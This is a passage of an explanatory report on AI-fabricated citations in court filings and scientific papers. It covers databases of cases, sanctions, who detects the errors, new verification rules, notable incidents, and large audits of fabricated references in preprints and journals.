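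The warnings also have a different purpose, which is to tell researchers that a decision contains citations nobody should rely on. If a judge mentions fake cases without reproducing the citations, the editors have less reason to add a warning, but Charlotin can still include the decision. UNC Law Library found the labelled decisions by searching for the wording of the warnings, which both companies had recently changed. The text of Lexis's new warning was not yet searchable.

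### Who files fabricated citations

Vaquill downloaded Charlotin's data on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the part of 2026 covered by the data.

Self-represented litigants make up a much larger share of cases involving fabricated citations than of litigation in general. The law firm MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* notes that they appeared in 27% of federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019. Prisoners' petitions made up 69% of those cases, so other self-represented litigants appeared in about 8% of federal civil cases.

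This does not show that people without lawyers are more careless with AI. They may use chatbots more often, and few have access to a commercial legal database. They may also be more likely to get caught. Their opponents in Charlotin's November 2025 entries include Citibank, Capital One and PNC Bank, which can pay lawyers to look up every cited case.

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, downloaded the US entries on 9 October 2025 and kept 114 cases involving lawyers or paralegals. She read the court orders, identified the firms involved and looked up their size. Some cases involved more than one firm, so her sample had 129 firms and government offices.

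Half of these (65) were lawyers practising alone, and another 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35, while 15 cases fit neither category. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool, which was ChatGPT in 18 of them and a Westlaw AI product in six.

The 90% share for solo and small firms is hard to interpret without knowing their share of all firms that go to court. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and she counts a firm of one lawyer the same as a firm of a thousand. Lawyers at large firms may also have colleagues who check a brief before they file it. The excess of plaintiffs' lawyers is also hard to interpret, because they may make more of these errors or the companies they sue may have more money to spend on finding the errors.

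### Records from the United Kingdom

Matthew Lee, a barrister in England, keeps a separate list of UK cases. He knew of two or three in February 2025 and had listed 100 by October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Employment tribunals accounted for 24% of the entries, the First-tier Tribunal for 21%, the High Court for 17% and the Upper Tribunal for 16%. Litigants without a lawyer were responsible for 64% and lawyers for 18%, while the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that the figures do not show which group makes more errors.

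Lawyers in the UK can also be referred to their regulator, as happened after an Upper Tribunal immigration case, *Munir*, in November 2025. A year later, a senior prosecutor cited an invented case in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting *The Guardian*, says that two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" and that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. Charlotin lists another High Court case, *Choksi v IPS*, in which a lawyer relied on Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results. Lawyers who use a search engine to check whether cases are real can now find invented ones there.

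### Who notices first

Charlotin's database has no column for who first noticed an error, and nobody appears to have published a count of who did. Pfefferkorn included cases in which the opponent, the court or both had found inaccuracies, but did not separate the cases by who found them. Bloomberg Law reports that opponents often point out fake cases and judges sometimes discover them.

Charlotin lists 50 decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025, and his notes on four of them include some information about who raised the problem. The opponent raised it in *Grimmer v. Citibank* and *Warfield v. Morehouse Truck Line*. The court identified the errors in *David v. George Chiala Farms*. In *Sifuentes v. Christian Brothers Automotive*, the court identified a fake citation that had already been flagged in the record.

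In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal, the bank's lawyers found that the borrower's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* says that the borrower's side then filed more fake citations, bringing the total in the appeal papers to 23.

In *Hoosier Vac*, a federal case in the Southern District of Indiana, the judge appears to have been the first to notice a fake citation. According to the court's *Report and Recommendation*, Magistrate Judge Mark Dinsmore could not find one of the cases cited in a brief filed in October 2024. He asked the lawyer, Rafael Ramirez, for the correct citation, but Ramirez could not find the case either. Dinsmore then identified fake citations in two more of Ramirez's briefs. Courts also found the errors in the Delaware case and in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, which UIC Law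 Library describes.

The order in which lawyers file documents affects who is likely to check them. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit decided in February 2026, the errors were in a reply brief. A reply brief is normally the last one in an appeal, so the other side has no scheduled chance to answer it and less reason to check its citations.

Judges have limited time to check for fabricated citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in 2025. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, of Laredo, Texas, wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding fake citations.

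Written decisions don't reliably show who first noticed a fabricated citation, because they omit the briefs that lawyers withdrew after a complaint and the bad citations that judges ignored. A researcher could get a better estimate by reading the full court files for a random sample of Charlotin's cases and checking whether the opponent complained before the judge raised the issue.

### The range of penalties

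Many decisions impose no penalty. Of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database in late January 2026, dated 9 to 23 January, 21 record a warning and nine record no consequence. In four more, the court had only ordered someone to explain why it should not impose a penalty. Five record a fine or an order to pay costs, and two record a referral to a disciplinary body. Courts warned 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants but only five of the 21 lawyers.

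Vaquill's larger count shows a similar pattern for US lawyers. Of the 587 entries, 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded professional sanctions.

*Hoosier Vac* shows how a court sets the amount of a fine. In February 2025 Dinsmore recommended $15,000 for the three briefs, writing that earlier penalties of up to $5,000 on other lawyers "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". Ramirez argued that the damage to his reputation made any sanction pointless. In the Southern District of Indiana's *Order on Report and Recommendation*, issued in May, the district judge rejected that argument but reduced the fine to $6,000. The judge took into account the reputational damage, Ramirez's efforts to learn about AI, and the court's referral of his conduct to Indiana's disciplinary commission.

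In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the lawyer Heather Hersh was defending a colleague against an earlier sanction. The opinion lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in her reply brief, almost all of them attached to real cases. Hersh said she had relied on public versions of the cases. The judges searched the summaries on several free legal websites and found none of the false quotations. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

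The largest payments often come from orders to cover the other side's legal fees. In the Colorado case *Lewis v. Eagle County*, the court imposed a $3,000 fine and later added $25,000 in costs. Bloomberg Law reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. The largest US total that Vaquill found for a lawyer was $110,204, from two orders in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

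Courts can also remove lawyers from cases or stop them from practising. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge in Massachusetts who barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases* (Amir, June 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides were using AI to argue. If neither side checks its own AI output, each is also less likely to catch the other's mistakes. Also in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

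Dismissal is harder to count as a penalty. TrustCitation, a website about citation errors, describes a Florida lawyer who filed AI-invented citations in eight related cases, four of which the court then dismissed. In *Grimmer*, by contrast, the claim probably failed for reasons other than the fabricated citations. Charlotin lists dismissal as the outcome but notes that the court declined to impose sanctions because the plaintiff had apologised.

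Penalties have not risen steadily. A Colorado lawyer was suspended for a year and a day in November 2023, though he had to serve only 90 days (*People v. Crabill*). In May 2026, a judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and create checking procedures at her firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). Later that month, an Indiana judge cut a recommended $7,500 penalty to $2,000, citing new guidance from the Seventh Circuit (Konnath, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, 2026).

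Several of the heavier penalties were for what lawyers did after someone found the error. Crabill falsely blamed an intern. In *Couvrette*, the court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supposedly supported was a cover-up. In *Lnu*, the court said that an earlier admission and apology might have led to a lesser penalty. This gives lawyers a reason to be honest once caught, but it does less to make them check before filing.

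### Whether penalties deter

Many judges and researchers have read the rising counts as evidence that penalties do not work. Elrod cited Charlotin's figure of 239 US cases involving lawyers and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Liu and colleagues likewise treated the growing number of filings as evidence against the prediction that sanctions would make lawyers more careful. But the number of reported cases depends on several things besides deterrence:

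reported cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a fabrication × share caught × share that reach the database

Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 10% contain a fabrication, and half of those reach the database, adding 50 cases. The next year they file 4,000 such briefs, and 5% contain a fabrication. If half of those again reach the database, it gains 100 cases, twice as many, even though each brief is half as likely to contain a fabrication.

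The decline in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Lawyers may have become more careful, or AI models may have improved. Opponents may also be checking citations less often, as Tsebelis's model predicts when penalties rise, or judges may have grown tired of writing about the problem.

The available figures don't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* gives the resulting rate as one in 41,000, but cautions that it includes only the errors someone caught and that most of the filings may not have involved AI. A better estimate would require the number of AI-assisted filings in each period and the share that contain a fabrication,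 whether or not anyone noticed.

Researchers could estimate that share by auditing filings from several years, but they would also need to know which filings involved AI, and court records seldom contain much information about this. Only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill examined include the name of a tool.

Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants is one way to test whether penalties deter fabricated citations. Both groups can use the same models, but lawyers face heavier penalties and can lose their licences. If penalties had deterred lawyers much more than other people, lawyers' share of the cases should have fallen. It was about 42% in the data Pfefferkorn downloaded in October 2025 and 40% a year later, which suggests little extra deterrence. The test is weak, though, because AI use may have grown faster among lawyers and hidden an improvement in their behaviour.

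Some lawyers repeat the mistake. Pfefferkorn found five who appeared in more than one of her 114 cases, including one whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days. A lawyer may have filed the next brief before a court penalised the first error, so these cases do not show that penalties failed to deter them. A better test would be to check everything lawyers file after a sanction.

### New filing rules

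Courts disagree about whether they need rules specifically for AI. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the 13 public comments argued that existing rules already required accuracy. The court agreed and published a reminder instead.

Other rule-makers have since moved towards explicit duties concerning citations. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Demir describes proposals in two other states. The State Bar of California would amend its rule on candour to require lawyers to verify citations, while Texas would require signers to state that their citations, quotations and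 holdings (what a court decided) are not fabricated. California also requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI.

The Texas wording more clearly covers errors like those in *Fletcher*, where most of the cited cases were real but the quotations were not. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database involved a real authority cited for something it did not support.

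A certification rule may help people who do not know that AI can invent cases, because it warns them before they file. It does not make citations easier to check or opponents more likely to check them. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risk and then file fabricated citations anyway. In *Smith v. Santander*, an Indiana case from November 2025, a self-represented plaintiff got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which Charlotin notes contained further invented material.

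Researchers could measure the effect of Florida's amendment by checking random samples of Florida filings from before and after May 2026 and comparing them with filings from a similar state that did not change its rules. Better AI models would affect both states, so a larger improvement in Florida would suggest that the rule made a difference.

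## Cases in which courts, opponents and legal databases missed the errors

In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers noticed the invented cases within two weeks. In other lawsuits, the opponent, the judge or both read invented material and missed it. Detailed accounts of these lawsuits show which check failed and often why. They can't be used to estimate how often checks fail, because a failure is recorded only after someone notices it.

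### Opponents who did not look

Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent in Los Angeles, sued two property owners over unpaid wages and commissions. She lost on summary judgment, a ruling that ends a suit without a trial, and appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, filed an opening brief with 23 quotations from earlier cases. The California Court of Appeal found that 21 of them were fabricated (*Noland v. Land of the Free*, 2025). Most of the cases were real, so a reader who only looked up their names would have found little wrong. For example, the brief attributed a quotation explaining a rule about summary judgment to *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real decision that never mentions summary judgment.

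In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, James Mixon (2025), a managing attorney at the same court, reports that Mostafavi used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then tried to check it with Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the false quotations remained. Mixon concludes that AI cannot verify AI. One case cannot support a claim that broad, and GPT-5, equipped with search tools, caught most of the bad citations in Liu and colleagues' test. A lawyer who opened the cited cases would have found the false quotations without AI.

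The property owners' lawyers answered Noland's arguments and won, but they apparently learned of the false quotations only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain them. The judges fined him $10,000, payable to the court. They refused to make him pay the owners' legal fees because the owners' lawyers had neither alerted the court to the false quotations nor filed a sworn statement of their fees. The owners still recovered their ordinary appeal costs. By contrast, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

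In *Nuvola, LLC v. Wright* (2025), a landlord-tenant dispute in Minnesota's Hennepin County District Court, the defendant's lawyer, Frederic Knaak, filed a brief seeking to move the case to arbitration. It cited several cases that did not exist. Knaak said he had given an AI program real cases from his own research and expected it to cite those, but he did not check the brief before filing it. The plaintiff's lawyer, John Braun, did not look up the cases either. He told Judge Laurie Miller that he had seen no need to because he thought he had the winning argument.

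Braun was right about the argument. Miller refused to send the case to arbitration because the agreement did not cover the dispute. Braun had little to gain from looking up Knaak's cases, since it would have taken time and probably would not have changed the result. Miller discovered the invented cases after the hearing, when she looked up the main cases that the lawyers had cited, and she had to hold a second hearing about them.

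She wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases. She fined Knaak $1,000, referred him to the state's disciplinary office and ordered him to give five presentations on the dangers of AI in legal work. She did not penalise Braun, but she reminded both lawyers that answering an opponent's argument includes a basic check of the cases it cites.

### How an invented case got into a court order

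Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted to share custody of a dog named Kyra with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), an invented case passed through their dispute as follows:

1. A friend sent Munoz a Reddit article about pet custody. It cited *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 decision of California's Supreme Court.
2. Munoz's cousin Roxanne Bonar, a lawyer who represented her for free, cited *Twigg* in a letter to Torres's lawyer. The letter also cited *Marriage of Teegarden* with a false reference and a false account of what the court had decided. Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court.
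3. Torres filed a reply that disputed Munoz's statements but did not question the case.
4. After a hearing in September 2024, a commissioner acting as the judge ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to draft the formal order. The lawyer's draft cited both cases, and the commissioner approved it.
5. Torres appealed, and in 2025 Bonar cited both cases again, this time to the appeals court.

The citation for *Twigg* leads to *People v. Mozingo*, a criminal case, so anyone could have exposed the error at any step with a single lookup. Torres's side did not tell a court that the cases were invented until August 2025 at the earliest, almost a year after the hearing.

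Bonar replied that both were "valid, published precedents" and accused Torres's side of incompetence. She added two more references for *Twigg* and an exact decision date, all false. She did not admit that *Twigg* was fictitious until the appeals court ordered her to produce an official copy. She later conceded that AI tools may have supplied some of the false details.

Bonar said she had assumed that citations in the trial court's official record "had already been vetted". But *Twigg*, which Torres's lawyer had put into the order, was a case that Bonar's own side had introduced. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) describes how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. Nobody had checked *Twigg*, but each new document that cited it made it look more as if someone had.

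The appeals court agreed that the commissioner had erred by relying on fictional cases. But it held that Torres had lost the right to complain, because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected to the citations. The order in favour of Bonar's client stood, although their side had introduced *Twigg*. Bonar had to pay $5,000 and report the sanction to the state bar. The judges recommended that California's court rule-makers consider rules for verifying citations, particularly in orders that the parties draft for a judge to sign.

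### The emerging duty to check the other side's citations

Other judges have begun to tell lawyers they should catch their opponents' invented cases. April Dawson, an associate dean at North Carolina Central University's law school, started tracking such rulings after *Noland* and told the ABA Journal that their language has grown stronger since (*More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*). In the federal appeal *Perez-Castillo*, the judges found the fake cases themselves and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed them. About half of the cases cited in the other side's brief either did not exist or were attributed to the wrong court.

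UIC Law Library describes a similar exchange in *Landberg v. City of New York*, an injury case from 2026. While preparing for oral argument, the appeals judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in the plaintiff's brief and ten others that it misrepresented. Lawyers for two defendants, a landowner and the city, had not raised the problem. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but concentrated on the part about the city. A second opposing lawyer adds little protection if each checks only the parts that affect their own client.

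The legal basis for requiring lawyers to check an opponent's filings is still weak. Rule 11 covers what lawyers sign themselves, and the duty of candour mainly concerns their own statements. UIC Law Library notes that lawyers must report substantial misconduct they know about, but have no general duty to investigate every filing by an opponent.

Thomas Wilkinson, a Philadelphia lawyer who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, objects to extending those rules. He told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers who have filed nothing inaccurate themselves would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". He accepts that a judge disappointed by a lawyer's lack of diligence may refuse that lawyer's requests. He also says that lawyers used to double-check an opponent's citations only when something looked odd, and that judges no longer find this good enough.

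His objection is strong in a case like *Nuvola*. Braun cited nothing false, and if courts fined lawyers like him, their clients would pay for checks that the other side should have done. The objection does not apply to *Torres Campos*, because Torres's lawyer submitted the draft order and was responsible for every citation in it.

Refusing fees, as the court did in *Noland*, avoids most of the problem, because lawyers who don't check lose only the chance to recover costs, while those who find an error may be paid for the work. Bloomberg Law's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) treats checking as "financial self-defense". In Tsebelis's model, a larger reward for opponents who find errors also makes more producers check their own work. But courts can award fees only when the opponent has a lawyer to pay, and many people in court don't have one.

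Even when an opponent finds an error, the judge may not act on it. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California Court of Appeal case, a mother sought a protective order for her son, and the father's lawyer filed a brief with fictitious case law. Her lawyers quickly pointed this out. The trial judge still relied on an invented case, according to Reason's *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*.

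### Rulings that skipped the judges' own review

Judges' staff also use AI, and the parties then have to catch the mistakes. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, sent him a list of errors. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases in which the courts had dismissed the claims, the result CorMedix wanted. Lichtman also found quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and statements that nobody had accused the company of making. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

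Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had a similar problem with a temporary restraining order, which is issued urgently and lasts until the court can consider a dispute properly. He issued it on 20 July 2025 in a suit by the Jackson Federation of Teachers. The defendants asked him to correct it, and he replaced it three days later. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists errors in the two judges' rulings, including misquoted state law and references to people who had no part in the case.

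In October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked them about AI, the judges explained what had happened. Neals (2025) wrote that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software. They said an early draft had reached the public docket without this review, but neither explained how.

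These two incidents therefore provide little evidence of how many errors the normal review catches. The weak point was that staff could publish a ruling that nobody had reviewed. AI's role became known through Grassley's questions rather than through the corrections. Wingate had earlier described the errors as "clerical".

Neals had told his staff about his generative AI ban only in conversation. He then put the ban in writing and strengthened his review procedure. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he receives it. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the copies to the final draft.

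The printing rule is a good way to catch fabricated citations, because nobody can print a case that Westlaw does not have, and a missing copy is easy to notice. It would be less reliable against misstatements of what real cases decided, like those in the CorMedix opinion, because somebody would have to read the printouts to catch them. Neither judge described a step that would stop staff from posting the wrong draft again.

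The defendants found the errors in both rulings. The CorMedix defendants had just lost, and winners have less reason to look for mistakes in a decision. *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, advises litigants to check every adverse decision for invented material, since that costs less than an appeal. It also quotes the federal courts' administrative office as saying that it does not systematically track incidents involving AI and court filings nationally.

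A delay in finding an error matters more when the error is in a judge's opinion, because other courts may rely on that opinion. Before Neals withdrew his opinion, lawyers in another securities case had cited it in a notice to support their claim. Opposing lawyers from the firm Cooley pointed out some of the errors, and the lawyers who had cited the opinion said they would withdraw the notice.

### A leading law firm and the Justice Department

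Small firms account for most of the known US cases involving lawyers, but large organisations have also missed AI errors. On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted in a letter to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations.

The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office manual also required them to check every AI-supplied citation independently. The people who prepared the motion did not follow these rules. The firm's general procedure for reviewing citations should have caught the errors whatever their source, but it missed them too.

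Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found the errors about a week after the filing. Sullivan & Cromwell then rechecked everything it had filed in the case and listed corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many fixed wrong page numbers. The motion also gave the wrong volume, page and year for a real case, *Soundview Elite*, so looking up the citation would not have led to it.

The firm attributed some of the motion's errors wholly or partly to people. It also found mistakes in its other filings that it did not think came from AI, including wrong titles for reports by the United Nations human rights office and Amnesty International. The ordinary citation review had evidently missed human mistakes as well. The firm corrected the motion and said it was considering whether to improve its training and review.

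Part of the motion asked for relief *ex parte*, meaning before the other side had notice of the request. A judge who grants such a request immediately does so without an opponent's help in finding errors. The producer's own check is therefore especially important in urgent matters, but haste makes it easier to skip.

Haste also contributed to a failure at the US Justice Department. Derence Fivehouse, a retired Air Force colonel and former civilian lawyer for the military, was representing himself in a suit over insurance coverage for weight-loss drugs. The government's lawyer, Rudy Renfer, misquoted a federal appeals court in his response. Renfer also misdescribed an earlier decision by the court he was addressing, according to Klemchuk's law-firm article *More Than a Fine*.

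Fivehouse alerted the court in December 2025. Renfer first blamed a clerical error, saying he had filed an unfinished draft (Law360, *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*). At a hearing in March 2026, he explained more fully that he had accidentally overwritten an earlier version, "felt panicked" and asked AI to rewrite it, then filed the result believing he had reviewed it (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error*, 2026). He announced his resignation at the hearing, and the judge later reprimanded him.

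Renfer happened to face an unusually capable opponent. FindLaw, a legal information site, notes that invented language can stand out to someone who has spent decades reading regulations and court opinions. Most people who sue the government without a lawyer lack that experience and might have missed the errors. Renfer's office later warned its staff about using AI and referred the matter to the Justice Department's internal ethics office, according to FindLaw.

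*2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (ABA Journal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the ethics office disclosed that it had referred two of the department's lawyers for possible professional discipline over AI use. The published summaries are anonymous, but one matches Renfer's case. The ethics office found that this lawyer had broken the rules "knowingly and intentionally", according to *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (Raw Story, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg Law report. The other lawyer had uploaded documents to a public AI program in breach of a protective order, which limits who may see material from a case. Opponents and judges could not have detected that breach by checking citations, because it left no error in a brief.

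Lawyers in other cases have also blamed a lack of time. In the Delaware case in which the court itself found AI-invented authorities, Law360 reports that the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had violated professional rules but fined only the other two. Time pressure plausibly leads lawyers to skip checks, but lawyers explaining a mistake to a judge have a reason to mention it, and these accounts do not show whether urgent filings contain more errors than ordinary ones.

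### How databases handle invented cases

Databases can spread an invented case even after a court has exposed it. Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata*. When Westlaw and Lexis loaded the opinion, they turned its citations into live links, according to UNC Law Library. A researcher could have clicked from one invented case towards others.

The companies should have caught this before publishing the ruling. A law librarian who was watching both services emailed his contacts there the next morning, though he doubts his messages had much to do with the correction. Within a few days both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the fake opinion's text with an image, so readers could still see what Castel had attached but could no longer follow its citations as if they were real.

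The two companies now routinely add warnings to decisions that discuss suspect citations, and they leave those citations in the text without links. Westlaw usually adds its warning within a day or two of loading the decision.

Both services have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case at the same reference. In the dog dispute, such a link would lead from *Twigg* to the criminal case *Mozingo*. Anyone who opened it would see the mismatch, but a reader who only noticed that there was a working link might take it as evidence that *Twigg* exists. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a change meant to prevent these links. It also planned to tell readers what was wrong with each suspect citation, such as an invented case, a false quotation or a false account of what a real case decided.

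These warnings work best when a court has already identified the bad citations and explained that a party supplied them, and they offer much less protection when the judge's own staff introduced the errors and nobody has noticed. The CorMedix opinion, with its false quotations, stood as an ordinary ruling under a judge's name for more than three weeks. Westlaw's standard notice that the unverified citations "are not attributable to the Court" would have been untrue of that opinion.

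## Audits of fabricated references in scientific papers

Researchers have looked up the references in millions of scientific papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. These audits come closer to showing how many fabricated references get past the usual checks than court records, which include only the invented cases that somebody noticed. The audits' estimates vary widely, though, and one researcher had to cut an estimate by a factor of more than a hundred.

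### Who is expected to look up references

Many scientists first post a paper as a preprint, a version that anyone can read before a journal or conference has accepted it. arXiv hosts preprints mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and bioRxiv hosts them in biology. Moderators at arXiv use automatic screening to help them reject unsuitable submissions, but their job does not include auditing reference lists. Journals and conferences send papers to referees, usually unpaid researchers in the same field, who judge the methods and importance of the work. After publication, a journal can correct a paper or retract it to mark it as unreliable.

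The people who check a paper's references can look them up in several indexes. Publishers register their works with Crossref, which holds more than 160 million records, and PubMed lists about 37 million biomedical papers. OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar gather records from many sources. A referee can look up a suspicious reference about as easily as a lawyer can look up a case.

Few researchers hold referees mainly responsible for accurate citations. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about their habits and received 94 usable responses. Of these, 91.5% put the main responsibility on authors, 3.2% on referees and 2.1% on publishers. Of the 30 respondents who answered questions about their work as referees, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Authors were not much more careful, since 41.5% of all respondents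 admitted to pasting reference entries into their papers without checking them. The sample is small, and actual habits may be worse because people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

Unlike opposing lawyers in a lawsuit, referees of scientific papers have little to gain from finding a false reference. Outsiders sometimes check the references instead. Retraction Watch (2026), a news site about errors and misconduct in research, reported that a librarian had looked up all 14 references in a Springer Nature journal article on bowel surgery and found that 12 did not exist. The author said that the wrong list had been included by mistake and supplied a second one, which also contained nonexistent sources.

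### An audit of 111 million references

The largest audit covers 2.5 million papers from four archives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked whether the title in each reference belongs to a real work. They went through five steps:

1. They extracted the references from each paper and separated out the titles.
2. They searched for each title in a combined index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references.
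3. They used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to set aside references to websites and other non-academic sources. This left 2.33% unmatched.
4. They cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54%.
5. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match, or if several other papers cited a work with the same title.

A reference that fails all five steps is not necessarily fabricated, because some real works are missing from every index and software garbles some titles. Both problems existed before ChatGPT, and the share of unmatched references stayed fairly steady from 2020 until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues used that earlier share as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated by language models. If 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references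 were fabricated. The method estimates how many references are fabricated but does not identify which ones.

| Archive | Contents | References checked | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
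| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published journal articles, mostly biomedical | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers checked a random 10% of PubMed Central's recent papers, but the monthly number in the table is for the whole archive. Their data end in August 2025. Assuming that the trends continued through December, they estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

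The estimate depends on the baseline staying the same. If authors had begun citing more works that the indexes are slow to add, the unmatched share would have risen without any fabrication. That explanation is less likely because the rise was steepest from mid-2024 and, within arXiv, was larger in subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). The same pattern holds for individual papers. The audit also misses invented references whose titles closely resemble real ones, and Zhao and colleagues consider their total a likely lower bound.

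Most affected papers contain only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A spot check will therefore usually miss the bad references.

Small teams and less experienced authors had higher rates of fabricated references. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on comparable papers. Co-authors may catch some errors before submission, and experienced researchers may recognise that a cited paper in their field does not exist. But inexperienced authors may also rely more on AI, and the audit cannot separate these explanations.

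### What gets past moderators and journals

Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, and the researchers estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation.

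The remaining 21.2% is not a catch rate for references, because a moderator who rejects a paper for incoherence also keeps out its fabricated references without looking at them. Even if moderators rejected one submission in 20 at random, they would stop about 5% of the fabrications. Referees have no part in arXiv's moderation, so the figure doesn't measure peer review either.

To study journals, the researchers found the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after publication. The sample includes only papers that a journal eventually published, so the share of fabrications that peer review catches could be higher than the remaining 14.7%. For example, if 1,000 preprints contained one fabrication each, journals rejected 300 of them because a referee noticed it,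 and 85.3% of the fabrications in the other 700 survived, the journals would have stopped about 403 of the 1,000, or 40%.

The true catch rate could also be lower than 14.7%. Authors may have found some errors themselves, or removed some references when they cut a passage for another reason. They may also have added new fabrications while revising, which a comparison that starts from the preprint would miss. The two percentages come from different archives, so multiplying them does not give the share of fabrications that would pass both checks.

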